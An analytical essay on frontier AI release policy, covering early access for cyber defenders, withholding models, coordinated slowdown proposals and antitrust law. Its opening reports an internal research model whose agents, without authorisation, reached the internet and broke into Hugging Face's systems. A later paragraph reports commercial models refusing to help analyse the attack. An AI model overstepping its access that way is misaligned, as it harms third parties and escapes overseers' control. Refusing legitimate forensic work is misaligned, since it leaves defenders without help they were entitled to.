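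A model can cause harm even if a lab never releases it. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into parts of its systems. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to IM1, a research model available only inside the company. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The agents worked together without authorisation, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented the intrusion.

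### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues model early access as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can release its new model to everyone, keep it from both sides, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker.

The defender and attacker then race over each software flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. The defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The better a player's model, the more likely each step is to succeed in a given week. With Mythos, for example, a player has a 31% chance of finding the flaw each week, so finding it takes 1 ÷ 0.31, or 3.2 weeks, on average.

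Adding up the steps gives these average times for one flaw, if early access lasts throughout:

| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both the attacker and the defender speeds them up, but it roughly doubles the attacker's lead, from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. The defender gets ahead only with early access. The table omits a second route of attack in the model, in which the attacker studies a released patch to find the flaw and attacks users who haven't installed it.

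The lab chooses the number of weeks, W, that maximises

u − cW

where u is the defender's welfare and c is what each week of delay costs the lab. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. With two flaws and c set at 0.05, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and costs the lab 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, for a net gain of 2.28. With only one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks.

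The length of the early-access window is not a serious recommendation, because Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay and instead tried a range of values. For Mythos, some early access was best at every value they tried, but the real cost could lie outside that range. The weekly success rates are also uncertain, because five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated them from benchmark results.

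A bigger problem is that the lab in the model values the defender's welfare as much as its own money. If it counted the defender's gain at only a third of its value, the 24-week window would be worth 1.16 to the lab and cost 1.2. The lab would then prefer immediate release to a 24-week delay, though a shorter delay might still be worthwhile.

The model also leaves out rival labs. If a frontier version lost share at the average rate on OpenRouter, releasing it 24 weeks late would leave it with only 19% of the share it would otherwise have had. Market growth and sales of older models would offset some of the loss, but few labs would accept it willingly. The model gives good reason to think that early access helps defenders, but much less reason to think that a lab will accept the loss to provide it.

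### Whom withholding delays

Early access protects nobody if attackers already have something as good. They might steal a model's weights, distil it, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable model from another lab. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders finish their protective work before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

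Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers take a little over a year (λ = 0.95). A two-month window then works 32% of the time, and a 24-week window works 58% of the time. No window, however long, works more than 72% of the time.

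If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance never exceeds 11%. A lab that wants to protect people should therefore help its partners ship patches quickly as well as give them more time.

Withholding a model also delays defenders outside the programme. In Commey's baseline, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it at that point would add more to the defenders' abilities. But withholding works best against amateur attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model and would gain almost its full benefit from a release.

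Commey focuses mainly on whether to publish weights. A lab that sells access through an API can still filter requests and ban customers, but filters can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in to its systems, commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands. Its team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

A lab may also restrict a model because doing so is profitable. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent on the lab, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

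### Proposals to slow down together

Waiting costs a lab much less if its rivals wait too, and several proposals try to secure this kind of joint delay.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). The company suggested missile treaties as a loose model. It said all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to prove they had complied, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports.

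According to Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but expects any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. This expectation fits its earlier decision to drop a promise to pause even if rivals did not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues for slowing AI development but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require audits and limit how fast AI can improve itself, and says Anthropic has taken voluntary first steps towards these rules.

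On 30 November OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argued that shared rules would keep careful labs from being left behind. But Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

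OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Labs usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but he doubts that loss alone can serve as a limit. Labs measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code and solve problems, so it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily game the measure and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

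The objection to limiting models by their loss is strong, because a lab could stop at the agreed loss and keep making its model better at hacking or research. But limiting computing power instead would miss improvements that get more out of the same chips. For this reason, an employee of the evaluator METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity, which is calculated from loss.

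Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how a lab divides its computing power. These measures are harder to compare between labs, but they would reveal more about a lab that slowed its releases but kept developing at full speed.

### Who could defect

Suppose a six-week delay costs a lab $300 million if it waits alone and $50 million if every lab waits. An agreement to delay would make waiting much cheaper, but a lab that secretly released its model might gain $300 million while the others waited. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million to make cheating unprofitable on average.

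OpenAI's proposal has no such penalty yet. Rivals could punish a lab that cheated by speeding up again, but only if they found out in time, and an internal model is much easier to hide than one on sale. Evaluators inside the labs and published figures would both help rivals detect cheating, although Pachocki acknowledges that competitors can also use OpenAI's perplexity scores to see where it stands.

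Labs that never signed an agreement to delay models are a harder problem, because closed labs that stopped improving their models would soon lose customers to open-weight models, which are only a few months behind. An agreement among American labs could probably hold for a few weeks, but one lasting a year would need Chinese labs to join or some other way to slow them.

Even getting the American labs to agree looks difficult. In September Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff, according to Siddiqui. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that he later took them through three proposals for slowing the industry. The article predicts that OpenAI will find any common plan hard to negotiate.

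### Government vetting before release

The US government has already intervened case by case. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and its order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. In both cases, legal or political risk meant that selling immediately was no longer a safe way to make money.

A regular review would change labs' incentives more predictably. If every frontier model had to pass a four-week review before sale, no lab could gain four weeks on its rivals by skipping the tests. Reviewing only some labs would put those labs at a disadvantage. Labs might avoid review by describing a major model as a minor update or selling first in another country.

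Vetting before release wouldn't stop a lab from using the model internally during those four weeks. It might encourage labs to run more experiments while they waited. Amodei's proposals for evaluators inside labs and a speed limit on self-improvement would apply to development as well as sales.

In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants labs to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have followed the rules. Liability would give a lab more reason to wait if it found a problem after its model had passed review. If releasing the model anyway would earn $100 million but add $150 million in expected damages, the lab would do better to fix the problem first.

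### What competition law permits

Competitors who agree to delay their products can break American antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. The law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a plain agreement to limit output is among the riskiest kinds legally. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

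European law also covers agreements to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The comparison with AI labs is imperfect because the carmakers were avoiding a safety improvement, but the case shows that an agreement about development can be illegal even when it doesn't involve prices.

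Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation can discourage useful cooperation even if the labs would win in court. Joint safety tests and incident reports are much safer legally than some other forms of cooperation, because they can improve products without limiting how much the labs sell. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Sharing release dates or prices would be riskier, because labs could use the information to stop competing. A joint pause is riskier still, because its purpose is to reduce or delay output.

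Pachocki's version of the limits may carry less legal risk because each lab would adopt them individually. The risk would rise if the labs privately negotiated the limits or promised to follow one another. Felstead suggests official guidance and legal safe harbours for safety cooperation. Labs can also jointly ask the government to impose a limit, since American law generally protects joint lobbying. A limit set by statute wouldn't depend on an agreement between competitors.
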